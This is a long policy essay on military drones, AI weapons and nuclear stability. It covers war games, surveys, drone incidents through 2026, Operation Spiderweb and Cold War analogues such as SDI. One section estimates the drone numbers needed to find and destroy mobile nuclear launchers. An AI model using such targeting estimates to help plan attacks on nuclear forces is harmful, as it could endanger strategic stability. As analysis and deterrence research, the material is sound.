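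Teams then learned how China had reacted. In one version, American intelligence reported a secret speech in which Xi said the time was ripe to take Taiwan, and China claimed control of the waters and airspace around the island. In the other, China protested and announced exercises, but called for calm and withdrew its boats from around the carrier group.

China's behavior changed the teams' recommendations, but the AI's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. It would be surprising if experienced officials saw no difference between a system that might be wrong 30% of the time and one that was wrong at most 5% of the time. The game could easily have missed a modest effect, because with 48 teams divided evenly, it could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more in how often teams chose a common option.

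Early choices predicted later ones. Of the teams that took an aggressive action in the first stage, 94% also took one in the second, compared with 65% of those that took a de-escalatory action first. These percentages make the teams sound more warlike than they were, because Lamparth and colleagues counted "Preserve Status Quo/Deter" as aggressive, along with spying and raising defense production. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective.

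The accident happened in every game, so the study can't show whether people forgive a machine's mistake more readily than a human one. Answering that would require a version in which a sailor fired on the boats by mistake.

In fall 2025, the Hoover Institution, which had helped develop the game, ran a version with the roles reversed. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a Chinese military leader alongside Washington staffers and China specialists. Their AI system had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group kept a person in charge of the final decision to fire, and none relaxed that rule as the crisis worsened. In the script, the system malfunctioned and killed American troops anyway.

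This game shows only what Americans think Chinese leaders would do, though real Chinese commanders might well be just as cautious, given the Communist Party's reluctance to delegate decisions. Morris's warning about mirror-imaging applies directly. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), on another Taiwan game, raises the same problem with Americans playing China.

The game closest to the current buildup gave both sides large drone forces of the kind Replicator was meant to provide. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Hoover set it in the South China Sea six years in the future to test safety rules for unmanned craft. The participants favored adopting such rules even if China refused. The scenario assumed that both drone forces already existed, so the players did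 not need to work out why either country had built its own.

### Surveys in Russia, China and the United States

Very few of the war-game players were Chinese or Russian, but some surveys have reached the public in both countries. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* combined a survey of Russians with a mathematical model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war slightly more likely by improving an attacker's chances, lowering the economic cost or making the fighting more popular at home. In the survey, robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention, which is evidence against the effect on popularity.

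The survey is modest evidence because the Russian government does not depend much on public support to start a war, and Russians may be careful about what they tell pollsters.

*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in China, the United States, Brazil and Germany. They varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk had similar effects in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. An earlier survey experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, also found that Americans' views depended heavily on whether they thought autonomous weapons made more errors than human-operated weapons.

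The public therefore seems to care more about accuracy than the specialists in Lamparth's game did. The comparison is loose because approving of a weapon in principle is different from deciding whether to switch it on while hostile boats surround a carrier.

Researchers have also studied blame, but mostly within one country. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) varied a weapon's autonomy and asked Americans how much they blamed drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians. In an international crisis, it would matter more whether the victims' government believed the killings were a mistake.

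The closest survey evidence on a buildup is a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults from April and May 2025, reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). In the poll, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% were opposed. Support rose to 53% if another country was developing them.

The 14-point rise fits the security dilemma, at least among the public, since people want to match a rival's weapons even if they dislike them. But Gallup did not ask respondents what they thought the other country intended. Some may have feared an attack, while others may only have wanted the United States to keep up. Gallup also did not offer the option of sabotaging the other country's program or attacking it first.

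### Responding to an incident and interpreting a buildup

None of these studies tests whether people can distinguish ordinary drone production from a bid for superiority.

| Study | What differed between versions | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg | Whether the lost aircraft had a crew | How American officers respond to a shootdown |
| RAND, 2020 game | Nothing, since there was one game | How a crisis between autonomous forces might escalate |
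| Lamparth and colleagues | AI accuracy, crew training and China's posture | How specialists manage a crisis after an AI accident |
| Peace Research Center Prague | Risk of hitting the wrong target, type of enemy | When the public accepts autonomous weapons |
| Gallup, reported by Axios | Whether another country is building AI weapons | Whether Americans want to match a rival |

Players in Lamparth's game changed their recommendations when China's aims and behavior changed, which suggests that specialists care about a rival's intentions. But the game largely revealed those intentions through an intelligence report of a secret speech by Xi. A government looking at a drone factory has no such report, or has one that it can't fully trust. China's actions also differed between the two versions of the game, so the players may have been responding to its claim on Taiwan's waters rather than to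 the speech.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a 2026 game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The states got through a crisis without going to war, and they avoided war again after the designers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. In another round, the designers changed that state's goals instead. AI players' reactions are poor evidence of how a government would behave, but researchers could copy the design with human players. Changing weapons and goals separately is the right way to find out which of them causes alarm.

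People who are calm about losing a drone might still be alarmed by a rival's stockpile. An American officer who would not start a war over the loss of a Predator could sensibly worry about 100,000 long-range drones near American bomber bases. Conversely, a government might regard a rival's drones as ordinary and still retaliate hard when one of them killed its soldiers. Lin-Greenberg's results are therefore no reason to feel reassured about a buildup, and RAND's don't show that a buildup is a bid for dominance.

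### An experiment on buildups

A suitable experiment would show participants intelligence summaries of a rival, keeping the number of drones it had built fixed at, say, 200,000 and randomly varying three other features.

| Feature | Possible versions |
|---|---|
| Range | 15, 200 or 1,500 kilometres |
| Autonomy | Remote control, terminal guidance, drones that choose their own targets, or unknown |
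| Stated aim | Stopping an invasion, achieving military dominance, or none given |

The most realistic description of the drones' autonomy would often be "unknown." Half the summaries could also mention a large datacenter with an unclear purpose, to test whether alarm about drones makes people more suspicious of a rival's AI work, which is the main danger for MAIM.

Participants would divide 100% among the three readings of a buildup: ordinary competition, instability and a bid for decisive superiority. Asking them to pick one reading would hide small suspicions, which can be enough to make a government act. Participants would also choose a response, such as building similar drones, buying defenses, offering talks, sabotaging the drone program, sabotaging the datacenter or striking first. Half of them should choose the response first, in case thinking about the rival's intentions makes them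 more suspicious.

The three features can combine in 36 ways, but the experiment wouldn't need a full sample for each combination. Researchers could compare everyone who read about 1,500-kilometre drones with everyone who read about 15-kilometre ones, whatever else their summaries contained. If the true rates of choosing sabotage were 20% in the first group and 10% in the second, about 200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so 800 participants would be enough for comparisons of this size on every feature. If the true rates were 4% and 2%, each group would need more than 1,100 people.

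Samples of that size are feasible for a survey but not for a war game in which each team counts as one observation. The practical approach would be to follow Lin-Greenberg and use a survey to measure the differences and a few games to learn people's reasons.

Recruiting the right participants would be harder than designing the scenarios. The Prague researchers included the Chinese public in an experiment on autonomous weapons, but the PLA is unlikely to let foreigners question its serving officers. Retired officers and scholars who attend unofficial talks would be reasonable substitutes. Lin-Greenberg warns that people may take more risks in a game than in reality, so the share who chose to strike first would be a poor forecast of real behavior, but the difference in that share between versions of the game would be more reliable.

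If range mattered much more than stated aims, a government could reassure its rivals by buying short-range drones, even if its ministers still talked about dominance. The name "Drone Dominance" might be harmful if stated aims mattered more. The worst result for MAIM would be if many participants chose sabotage and the drones' range, autonomy and stated aims made little difference. States that followed the advice to build drones would then have no obvious way to make them look safe.

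## Drone incidents and strikes near nuclear forces

Over the past decade, governments have seized, rammed and shot down one another's drones without going to war over them. That record fits the restraint American officers showed in Lin-Greenberg's war games, but most of the incidents happened far from nuclear weapons. The best evidence on whether drones could disable a rival's second-strike force is Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases in June 2025.

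### Clashes outside a war

On December 15, 2016, the crew of a Chinese navy ship pulled an American underwater glider out of the South China Sea, about 90 kilometres from the Philippines, as an American survey ship was coming to collect it. The glider measured temperature and salinity, which help a navy predict how sound will travel underwater. The United States protested, and China returned it five days later.

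A much more dangerous clash took place in June 2019, when Iran shot down a Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump prepared airstrikes on Iranian sites, then called them off, saying they would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States imposed new sanctions and reportedly attacked Iranian military computers. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have hit an American plane nearby with 35 people aboard, but chose not to.

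So both governments treated the presence of a crew as important. That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia within days and then killed Iran's most prominent general, Qassem Soleimani.

In March 2023, two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea until one of them struck its propeller. The operators had to bring the drone down in the water. Russia denied any contact, the United States published video from the drone, and American surveillance flights continued.

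In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland during a raid on Ukraine, and NATO fighters shot down at least three. Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which commits allies to talk but not to fight, and the alliance sent more aircraft and air defenses to its eastern flank. Russia denied targeting Poland. Many of the drones were unarmed decoys, and nobody died. According to the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, a missile from a Polish F-16 probably did the worst damage, to a house in the village of Wyryki.

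### The Iran war

The United States and Iran were already at war when Iranian drones killed Americans in 2026. The war began on February 28 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That day, American forces used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone, in combat for the first time. Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, put its price at around $35,000 and described it as reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. Attacking Iran with a copy of its own drone looks like ordinary competition.

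The next day, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at an operations center in Kuwait. The center was in a civilian port, more than 10 miles from the main Army base, and had little protection, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. soldiers killed in Iranian drone strike on operations center* (2026).

A ceasefire between the United States and Iran took effect in April. In late June, an Iranian drone attacked a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and American forces responded with strikes on missile and drone stores and radar sites (CBS News, *U.S. strikes targets in Iran after Iranian drone attack on cargo ship*, 2026). More attacks on ships and a second round of American strikes followed (ABC News, *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down*, 2026), and the ceasefire collapsed in early July.

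American forces then used one-way attack sea drones for the first time, according to Egypt Independent's *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (2026). The following week, The Week's *Two US troops killed in Jordan as Iranian drone attack shatters ceasefire* (2026) reported the first American deaths from Iranian fire since March. Iran had used ballistic missiles as well as drones, so the drones may not have caused the deaths.

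Both sides paused attacks in late July. Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026) mentioned reports that dwindling munitions were holding back plans for further escalation. Cheap drones contribute to such shortages. By Simkins' figures, a $4 million Patriot interceptor costs as much as 114 Shaheds. In late November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described continuing strikes, less intense than in the first weeks of the war. On December 3, American forces destroyed an Iranian mine-laying sea drone, the second in a week, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

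| Incident | What was hit | Deaths | Reply | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South China Sea, 2016 | US underwater glider | None | Protest | China returned the glider |
| Strait of Hormuz, 2019 | US surveillance drone | None | Sanctions and a reported cyberattack, after Trump cancelled airstrikes | No war |
| Black Sea, 2023 | US Reaper | None | Protest and published video | US flights continued |
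| Poland, 2025 | Polish airspace | None | NATO shot down some drones and reinforced its eastern flank | No wider clash |
| Kuwait, March 2026 | US operations center | Six US soldiers | Part of a war already under way | Fighting went on until April |
| Strait of Hormuz, June 2026 | Cargo ship | – | US strikes on weapons stores and radar | The ceasefire collapsed |
| Jordan, July 2026 | Air base used by US troops | Two US troops, with a third missing | Part of renewed fighting | A pause, then more strikes |

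The table doesn't show that deaths cause escalation, because all the fatal attacks came during a war, when both sides were already using force. After the attack on the cargo ship, the United States carried out strikes much like the ones it had cancelled in 2019. The ship had people aboard, but the bigger difference from 2019 is probably that the two countries had been at war that spring.

### Which incidents become famous

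These incidents are a biased sample because most lost drones never make the news individually. The loss of one drone in 2019 nearly led to airstrikes, but the individual Reaper losses in the Iran war are little known. The United States lost at least 45 Reapers in that war, a quarter of its prewar fleet, according to The Jerusalem Post, which cited the Washington Post. Those losses cost more than $1.3 billion, or about $29 million per drone, by the estimate in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

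The cause of a drone loss can be unclear. A defense official said in July that Iran had downed roughly 30 Reapers. Other Reapers crashed after their operators lost the link to them, and Iran may have shot down more since then.

Such lists also leave out incidents that lead to war, because those are remembered as part of the war. If Trump had let the 2019 strikes go ahead and Iran had retaliated, historians would now describe the shootdown of the Global Hawk as the start of a war. Four peacetime incidents without a war are also very little evidence. Even if they were a random sample, they would be compatible with a risk of war as high as 53% per incident. The true risk is surely far lower, since drones are so often lost without a war following, but famous cases can't show how much lower.

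### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine spent more than 18 months preparing its attack on Russia's bomber bases. Its agents smuggled about 150 small drones into Russia, hid them in wooden cabins and loaded the cabins onto cargo trucks, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. On June 1, 2025, the drones took off from the trucks near the bases. The bases included Olenya, in the Arctic nearly 1,800 kilometres from Ukraine, and Belaya, in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres away.

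United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reported that 117 drones attacked five airfields. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists a slightly different five and reports that the strike on Ukrainka, in the Far East, failed because the munitions exploded on the way. If each of the five bases was meant to get about 30 drones, or about 150 in total, that failure would explain most of the difference between 150 and 117.

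Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and detonated when they reached the target. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) could not confirm this. It noted that Russian crews had laid tires across the wings of some aircraft to confuse weapons that compare sensor images with stored ones.

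The Russian defense ministry said it had repelled the attacks at three bases and that several aircraft had caught fire at the other two. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov later said that these aircraft were damaged, not destroyed. Satellite pictures contradict both his account and the larger Ukrainian claims. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025), an Arms Control Association report, gives a likely toll of 12 aircraft. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025) reports the American estimate, and The Insider collected independent analysts' counts.

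| Who counted | Attacked or hit | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | 41 aircraft hit | – |
| Andriy Kovalenko, Ukrainian official, quoted by TWZ | – | At least 13 |
| DeepState, from SBU video | 25 attacked | – |
| CyberBoroshno | 22 or 23 hit | – |
| US officials | About 20 hit | 10 or 11 |
| Emil Kastehelmi, Black Bird Group | Up to 19 bombers hit | 11 bombers |
| Liang | – | 11 bombers and a cargo plane |
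| Russian officials | "Several" caught fire | None admitted |

Outside counts are similar, at about 20 aircraft hit and 11 bombers destroyed, or roughly one bomber destroyed for every 11 drones. Some of the damaged aircraft may already have been unfit to fly.

Only seven of the destroyed bombers were Tu-95MS, the long-range type covered by the New START nuclear treaty, or about 13% of the 52 that the Federation of American Scientists had estimated were in service. The other four were shorter-range Tu-22M3s. Russia can't easily replace either type because it stopped building both decades ago. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) also reports significant delays in its bomber upgrades. But the raid came nowhere near disarming Russia, which in 2026 still had 327 land-based intercontinental missiles and more than 200 missiles for its submarines.

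Ukraine also had an ordinary military reason to attack, because Russia was using these bombers to launch conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. The SBU's video showed some of the bombers already loaded with missiles. Even so, the attack left Russia with fewer bombers for a nuclear war, and its planners would have to take that into account.

### Russia's reply

On June 6 Russia retaliated by sending 407 drones and 45 missiles at Ukraine, by the Ukrainian air force's count. Its defense ministry called the raid a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts", but without that label the raid would have been hard to distinguish from Russia's ordinary bombing. Russia had sent 472 drones the night before Spiderweb, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*. Negotiators from the two countries met in Istanbul the day after Spiderweb, as planned,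 and agreed to exchange prisoners.

Russia's more lasting response was to move aircraft. United24 Media reported that Russia relocated Tu-160 bombers to Ukrainka after the attack on Belaya, apparently to keep them farther from towns and important infrastructure. Under the security dilemma, a state would be expected to move its bombers out of reach when attack has the advantage. A state that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail would probably react much more strongly.

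### What the doctrine allows

Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine about six months before Spiderweb. The revised doctrine allows nuclear use if Russia has "reliable information about a massed launch (takeoff) of means of aerospace attack" (in translation), which include drones, and they then cross Russia's border. Another condition, kept from the 2020 version, is an attack on critical facilities that would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Under the new text, aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support also counts as a joint attack. Moscow describes Ukraine's war effort in these terms.

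On a literal reading, Ukraine has met the border condition many times, for example during its Hornet campaign. Spiderweb did not meet it, because the drones took off inside Russia, but it came closer to meeting the condition about critical facilities, as did a Ukrainian drone strike on an early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024. Russia has not responded to any of these attacks with nuclear weapons.

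The text leaves Russia plenty of room for restraint, since it permits nuclear use in some circumstances without requiring it and doesn't specify how many drones make a launch "massed". The revision was also partly a message to Western governments. A month earlier, Defense News' *Russia flaunts doomsday weapons to curb Western support for Ukraine* (2024) described how often Putin had made nuclear threats that year.

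The threat may not be empty. The writer Anatol Lieven, quoted in *STRATDELA #48* (STRATDELA Newsletter, 2026), argues that Russia has answered Western help for deep strikes with limited hybrid attacks meant as warnings, and that Western commentators wrongly attribute its failure to attack NATO to fear. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons to follow up a raid. Russia could tolerate a hundred Ukrainian drones a night but react very differently to the same number from the United States, because those might be clearing the way for a nuclear strike.

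### Why bombers are the easy target

A parked bomber is about as exposed as a strategic weapon can be. Its base doesn't move and commercial satellites photograph it, so an attacker can spend 18 months planning a strike without the plan going out of date. The aircraft has a thin skin and often holds a lot of fuel, so a small charge in the right place can start a fire that destroys it. The day after Operation Spiderweb, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, suggested that Americans might well ask what they would do if they were attacked the same way.

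A mobile missile launcher is a very large truck that leaves its garage in a crisis and hides, usually in forest. An attacker has to find it and then hit it before it moves again. A submarine on patrol is even harder to attack. Radio waves and light don't travel far through seawater, so a flying drone can't see or damage a submerged submarine, and underwater drones are slow. Missiles in silos don't move, but a few kilograms of explosive won't get through a reinforced lid.

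A launcher in its garage or a submarine at the pier is in a known location, much like a bomber, and small drones smuggled nearby might damage it. Spiderweb therefore mainly illustrates the danger in the hours before a force disperses. A government concerned about this danger would send its launchers and submarines out earlier in a crisis, which would protect them, but the other side could see it as preparation for an attack.

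An attacker also needs nearly complete success. Russia has about 200 mobile launchers, many able to carry perhaps three warheads each. Suppose each launcher has the same, independent chance of being destroyed:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers expected to survive, out of 200 | Chance of destroying all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

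If an attack were 95% effective, Russia could still retaliate with up to 30 warheads, not counting those on its submarines. A smaller force is much more vulnerable. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers would have an 82% chance of destroying them all.

### Searching for launchers

Finding the launchers takes far more drones than hitting them. A drone that scans a strip 2 kilometres wide while flying at 100 km/h covers 200 square kilometres an hour. Checking 1,000,000 square kilometres (about the size of Egypt) every hour would take 5,000 such drones in the air at all times.

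That fleet size is a minimum. If each drone flies for ten hours and then needs five on the ground to refuel, the fleet must grow to 7,500. If defenders and accidents remove 1% of the airborne drones each hour, the owner loses 1,200 a day, which would cost $42 million at the price of a LUCAS. If the area has 100,000 large trucks and the software mistakes one in a thousand for a launcher, each hourly pass would also produce 100 false alarms to check.

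In an hour, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within an area of about 5,000 square kilometres, so another drone would have to start a new search. Checking more often is expensive, but knowing where to look makes the search much easier.

| Search | Drones needed in the air |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 square kilometres, every hour | 5,000 |
| The same area, every ten minutes | 30,000 |
| A known patrol area of 100,000 square kilometres, every hour | 500 |
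| 20,000 kilometres of road that launchers can use, every hour | 200 |

Countries that build drones by the million could afford any of these numbers, but most of their drones could not fly far enough or carry good enough sensors. Keeping the drones flying over a nuclear power's territory would be harder. Russia would notice thousands of foreign drones entering its territory and would find them hard to distinguish from the massed launch described in its doctrine. It would also have time to fire the missiles on its launchers.

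The last two rows are a better reason for concern. Satellites, intercepted messages and software that learns where launchers usually go could narrow the search so much that a few hundred long-range drones would be enough. A rival worried about its second-strike force should therefore pay more attention to the intelligence that directs the drones than to the number of drones produced.

### Will AI expose second-strike forces?

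Scholars disagree about how far this could go. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could undermine mutual assured destruction in several ways. Small AI-steered drones and other autonomous weapons might knock out command posts and even nuclear weapons very quickly. AI-based intelligence could make missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and AI advice could make leaders more likely to go to war.

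This gives small drones a bigger role than Hendrycks and colleagues do. They put even "next-generation" drones in their lower tier of superweapons. The search example mostly supports that ranking, since drones add little until their operator knows roughly where to send them. But a state that already had very large numbers of long-range drones would have less left to build after a breakthrough in locating launchers.

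In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were more skeptical that AI would soon free a nuclear power from the fear of retaliation, because an attacker would need extraordinary confidence that it could neutralize all of its rival's nuclear forces at once. Delaney makes a similar argument in a review of MAIM. Defenders, too, can use AI to plan less predictable patrols or design better decoys.

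The skeptics have the stronger case on what drones can do now. Spiderweb had 18 months of preparation, complete surprise and stationary targets, but destroyed only about a quarter of the aircraft that Ukraine said it had hit. No leader could responsibly start a nuclear war expecting similar results. The skeptics' argument is weaker for the smallest arsenals, and would also be weaker if sensors improved faster than ways of hiding from them.

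A second-strike force could also become more dangerous if its owner wrongly feared that it was vulnerable. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses automating retaliation as one response to that fear. The Soviet Union partly did this with a system called Dead Hand, so that a first strike on leaders and communications could not prevent a reply. The weapons that prompt the fear include hypersonic missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones, which leave less time for a decision.

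AI might reduce the fear if it made early-warning systems more accurate, since a state that expects to detect a real attack has less need to assume the worst. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) repeats the pair's argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. The Soviet experience shows the risks. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. Soviet intelligence also had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of a real one. That autumn, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise. A few dozen unidentified drones near a missile garrison would be a much better reason for alarm than that exercise was.

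## How rivals read earlier American weapons programs

Chinese and Russian leaders' private discussions of American drones may stay secret for decades. Older cases are easier to check because historians can use Soviet documents and forty years of later writing to compare what rivals feared from American programs with what the United States went on to build.

### Assault Breaker and precision weapons

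In the 1970s, NATO planners expected a Soviet attack on Western Europe to come in waves, or echelons. The first would breach the defenses and the later ones would pour through. The 1973 Arab-Israeli war made such an attack look even harder to stop. The two sides lost more armor and artillery than the US Army had in Europe, according to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, and some feared that such losses would force NATO to use nuclear weapons even sooner than it had expected.

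In 1978 the Pentagon began Assault Breaker, a research program to destroy the later waves of a Soviet attack without nuclear weapons. An airborne radar would find tank columns far behind the front, and missiles would release smaller guided weapons above them. The parts worked in tests against parked tanks in 1982, but the Pentagon never fielded the complete system. Two systems developed from it, a radar aircraft and a long-range missile, were first used in combat against Iraq in 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

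Soviet officers had started thinking about such weapons on their own. Adamsky (2010), in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, dates their theory to the mid-1970s, before Western armies had settled on new doctrines. It held that sensors, computers and accurate missiles would together change war as much as tanks and nuclear weapons had. Its most powerful advocate was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984. Soviet analysts took the American work as confirmation and, according to American sources that Adamsky cites, gave the US military far more credit than it deserved. They saw a revolution in warfare where NATO commanders saw a new way to hit the second wave. American planners later borrowed from the Soviet theory.

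In 1984 Marshal Ogarkov said that new technology was making conventional weapons "almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction". *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (FitzGerald 1987) collects many similar statements from Soviet military publications. Major General V. Makarevskiy wrote that precision weapons could do many jobs once reserved for tactical nuclear weapons, and that missiles with conventional warheads could fly up to 2,500 kilometres, as far as an American nuclear cruise missile. Another writer noted that these weapons would leave no radioactive ground for the attacker's own troops to cross. Their expected targets included airfields, command posts and, according to Major General F. Gontar, the Soviet Union's nuclear missiles.

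Gontar came closest to fearing for the nuclear deterrent. Ogarkov seems not to have shared that fear. He wrote in 1983 that a defender would always keep enough nuclear weapons for a devastating reply, so only "suicides" would gamble on a nuclear first strike. He worried instead that Western technology would cancel the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Some officers thought NATO could then win a war in Europe and overthrow Communist governments there without either side firing a nuclear weapon. Such a victory resembles what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance.

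Some of this alarm was insincere. FitzGerald cautions that Soviet writers often described "U.S. doctrine" when they meant their own present or future plans, so a warning about an American surprise attack might partly describe Soviet plans for one. The General Staff also wanted a larger budget, which gave it a reason to exaggerate the threat.

Soviet planners copied American weapons and also planned ways to counter them. They designed "reconnaissance-strike complexes", which would link sensors, commanders and missiles so closely that a target would have little time to move. They also planned to send armored divisions into NATO's rear early in a war, before American missiles could hit them waiting behind the front. They practiced these ideas in large exercises from 1981 to 1984. Although meant for wartime, the plan for an early attack would have given both sides a reason to hurry in a crisis.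 Nikolai Portugalov, a Soviet commentator, made a more frightening threat in *Moscow News* in December 1984. He wrote that a side facing such missiles would have no choice but nuclear retaliation and would have to automate it in advance. He was probably trying to scare the newspaper's many foreign readers.

Soviet theorists also concluded that attack and defense now used the same weapons and were almost impossible to tell apart, one of the conditions that make the security dilemma severe.

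The Soviet Union never fielded most of what Ogarkov wanted. Its economy couldn't supply enough of the electronics, and a big increase in military spending was not possible under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Ogarkov had already lost his post in September 1984. Many Western analysts believed his demands for new technology were the reason, but FitzGerald found no evidence of a dispute within the military over new technology. Adamsky gives more weight to his feud with the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over the invasion of Afghanistan, though they also disagreed about what to buy.

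### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced research into a defense against ballistic missiles, soon known as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars". Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate, the same concern that Golden Dome raises today. The United States was also modernizing its missiles and about to place new ones in Europe, and Soviet leaders saw these steps as a coordinated effort to overturn the nuclear balance.

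It is hard to find a closer historical match for the missile defense that Hendrycks and colleagues list as a possible route to a strategic monopoly.

Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response to Reagan's Star Wars program, largely from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defense industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov studied lasers and other beam weapons and concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. The defense industry went ahead anyway, and was enthusiastic about Reagan's program because it helped to justify Soviet ones.

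In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs, D-20 for ground-based missile defenses and SK-1000 for space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. It did not commit to deploying anything, but wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed it. Many of the projects dated from the 1970s, and the industry included the Mir space station in SK-1000, probably to secure its funding. Concern that such weapons might be destabilizing played almost no part in the decision. An American analyst who learned of the programs could easily have attributed them to fear or ambition, when they were partly an attempt to get funding.

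Skif, a laser weapon meant to attack satellites, shows how quickly Soviet priorities changed. In 1985 the leadership ordered engineers to hurry a mock-up into orbit. Testing missile defenses in space was a central dispute when Gorbachev and Reagan met at Reykjavik in October 1986, which made a Soviet weapons test in space an embarrassment. Officials removed the weapons experiments from the spacecraft in February 1987. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment, and in May a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

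By then Soviet engineers had designed cheaper countermeasures. The set approved in the summer of 1987 included rocket engines that would burn out sooner, decoys, and missile bodies that rotated so a laser couldn't keep heating the same spot. One design gave a heavy missile eight separate second stages, so the defense would soon have to hit eight targets. Other weapons would attack the American satellites. Most of these measures used proven technology and were fairly inexpensive. The Soviet Union didn't deploy the missile countermeasures, which it planned in case arms talks failed or the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defenses. But the plans made leaders confident enough to drop their objections to SDI and sign a treaty that year eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

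The Soviet responses Podvig describes don't include sabotage of American laboratories. The anti-satellite weapons were meant for use against a system in orbit, which was still years away. Soviet leaders could wait because their scientists expected the American weapons to take more than fifteen years and their engineers knew how to defeat them. A government that expected a rival's AI to become decisive within months would have neither that much time nor a known countermeasure. Soviet engineers also knew a good deal about what SDI was supposed to do, and some Soviet scientists had studied it with American colleagues. Superintelligence projects may be much more secret.

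Historians still argue about whether SDI helped to end the Cold War. On one account, it convinced Soviet leaders that they couldn't afford another technological race. Gerold Yonas, the program's first chief scientist, believes it played some role, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig finds that SDI mostly got in the way of arms control. Podvig (2013) had earlier argued that it prompted new Soviet missile projects instead of discouraging investment in missiles. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that the literature had relied almost exclusively on American sources. The Soviet documents therefore deserve more weight, although they are the papers of an adviser on the defense industry and can't show everything Gorbachev feared.

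### The Third Offset and intelligentization

In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset Strategy, a search for technologies that would offset the growing strength of China and Russia. Pentagon officials counted nuclear weapons as the first offset. The second was stealth aircraft and the precision weapons that had impressed Ogarkov. The third, according to a Hoover Institution essay, centered on learning systems, teams of people and machines, and autonomous weapons hardened against cyberattack.

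Chinese analysts published hundreds of papers about the US Third Offset Strategy and disagreed widely about its purpose. Fan Gaoyue (2017) reported in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* that some considered it a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, some a hoax to hide American weakness, and others a real attempt to gain technological superiority. Chinese commentators later voiced similar suspicions, calling Replicator a conspiracy and Hellscape a ploy.

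Fan, a retired PLA senior colonel, believed that the second offset had contributed to the collapse of the Soviet economy and that China would not "follow the track of the overturned cart". He expected China to develop the technologies it needed most, including unmanned systems, without trying to match every American project. His claim about the Soviet economy is doubtful, since the Soviet military never got the money to build Ogarkov's weapons in quantity, but his advice to compete more cheaply was sensible.

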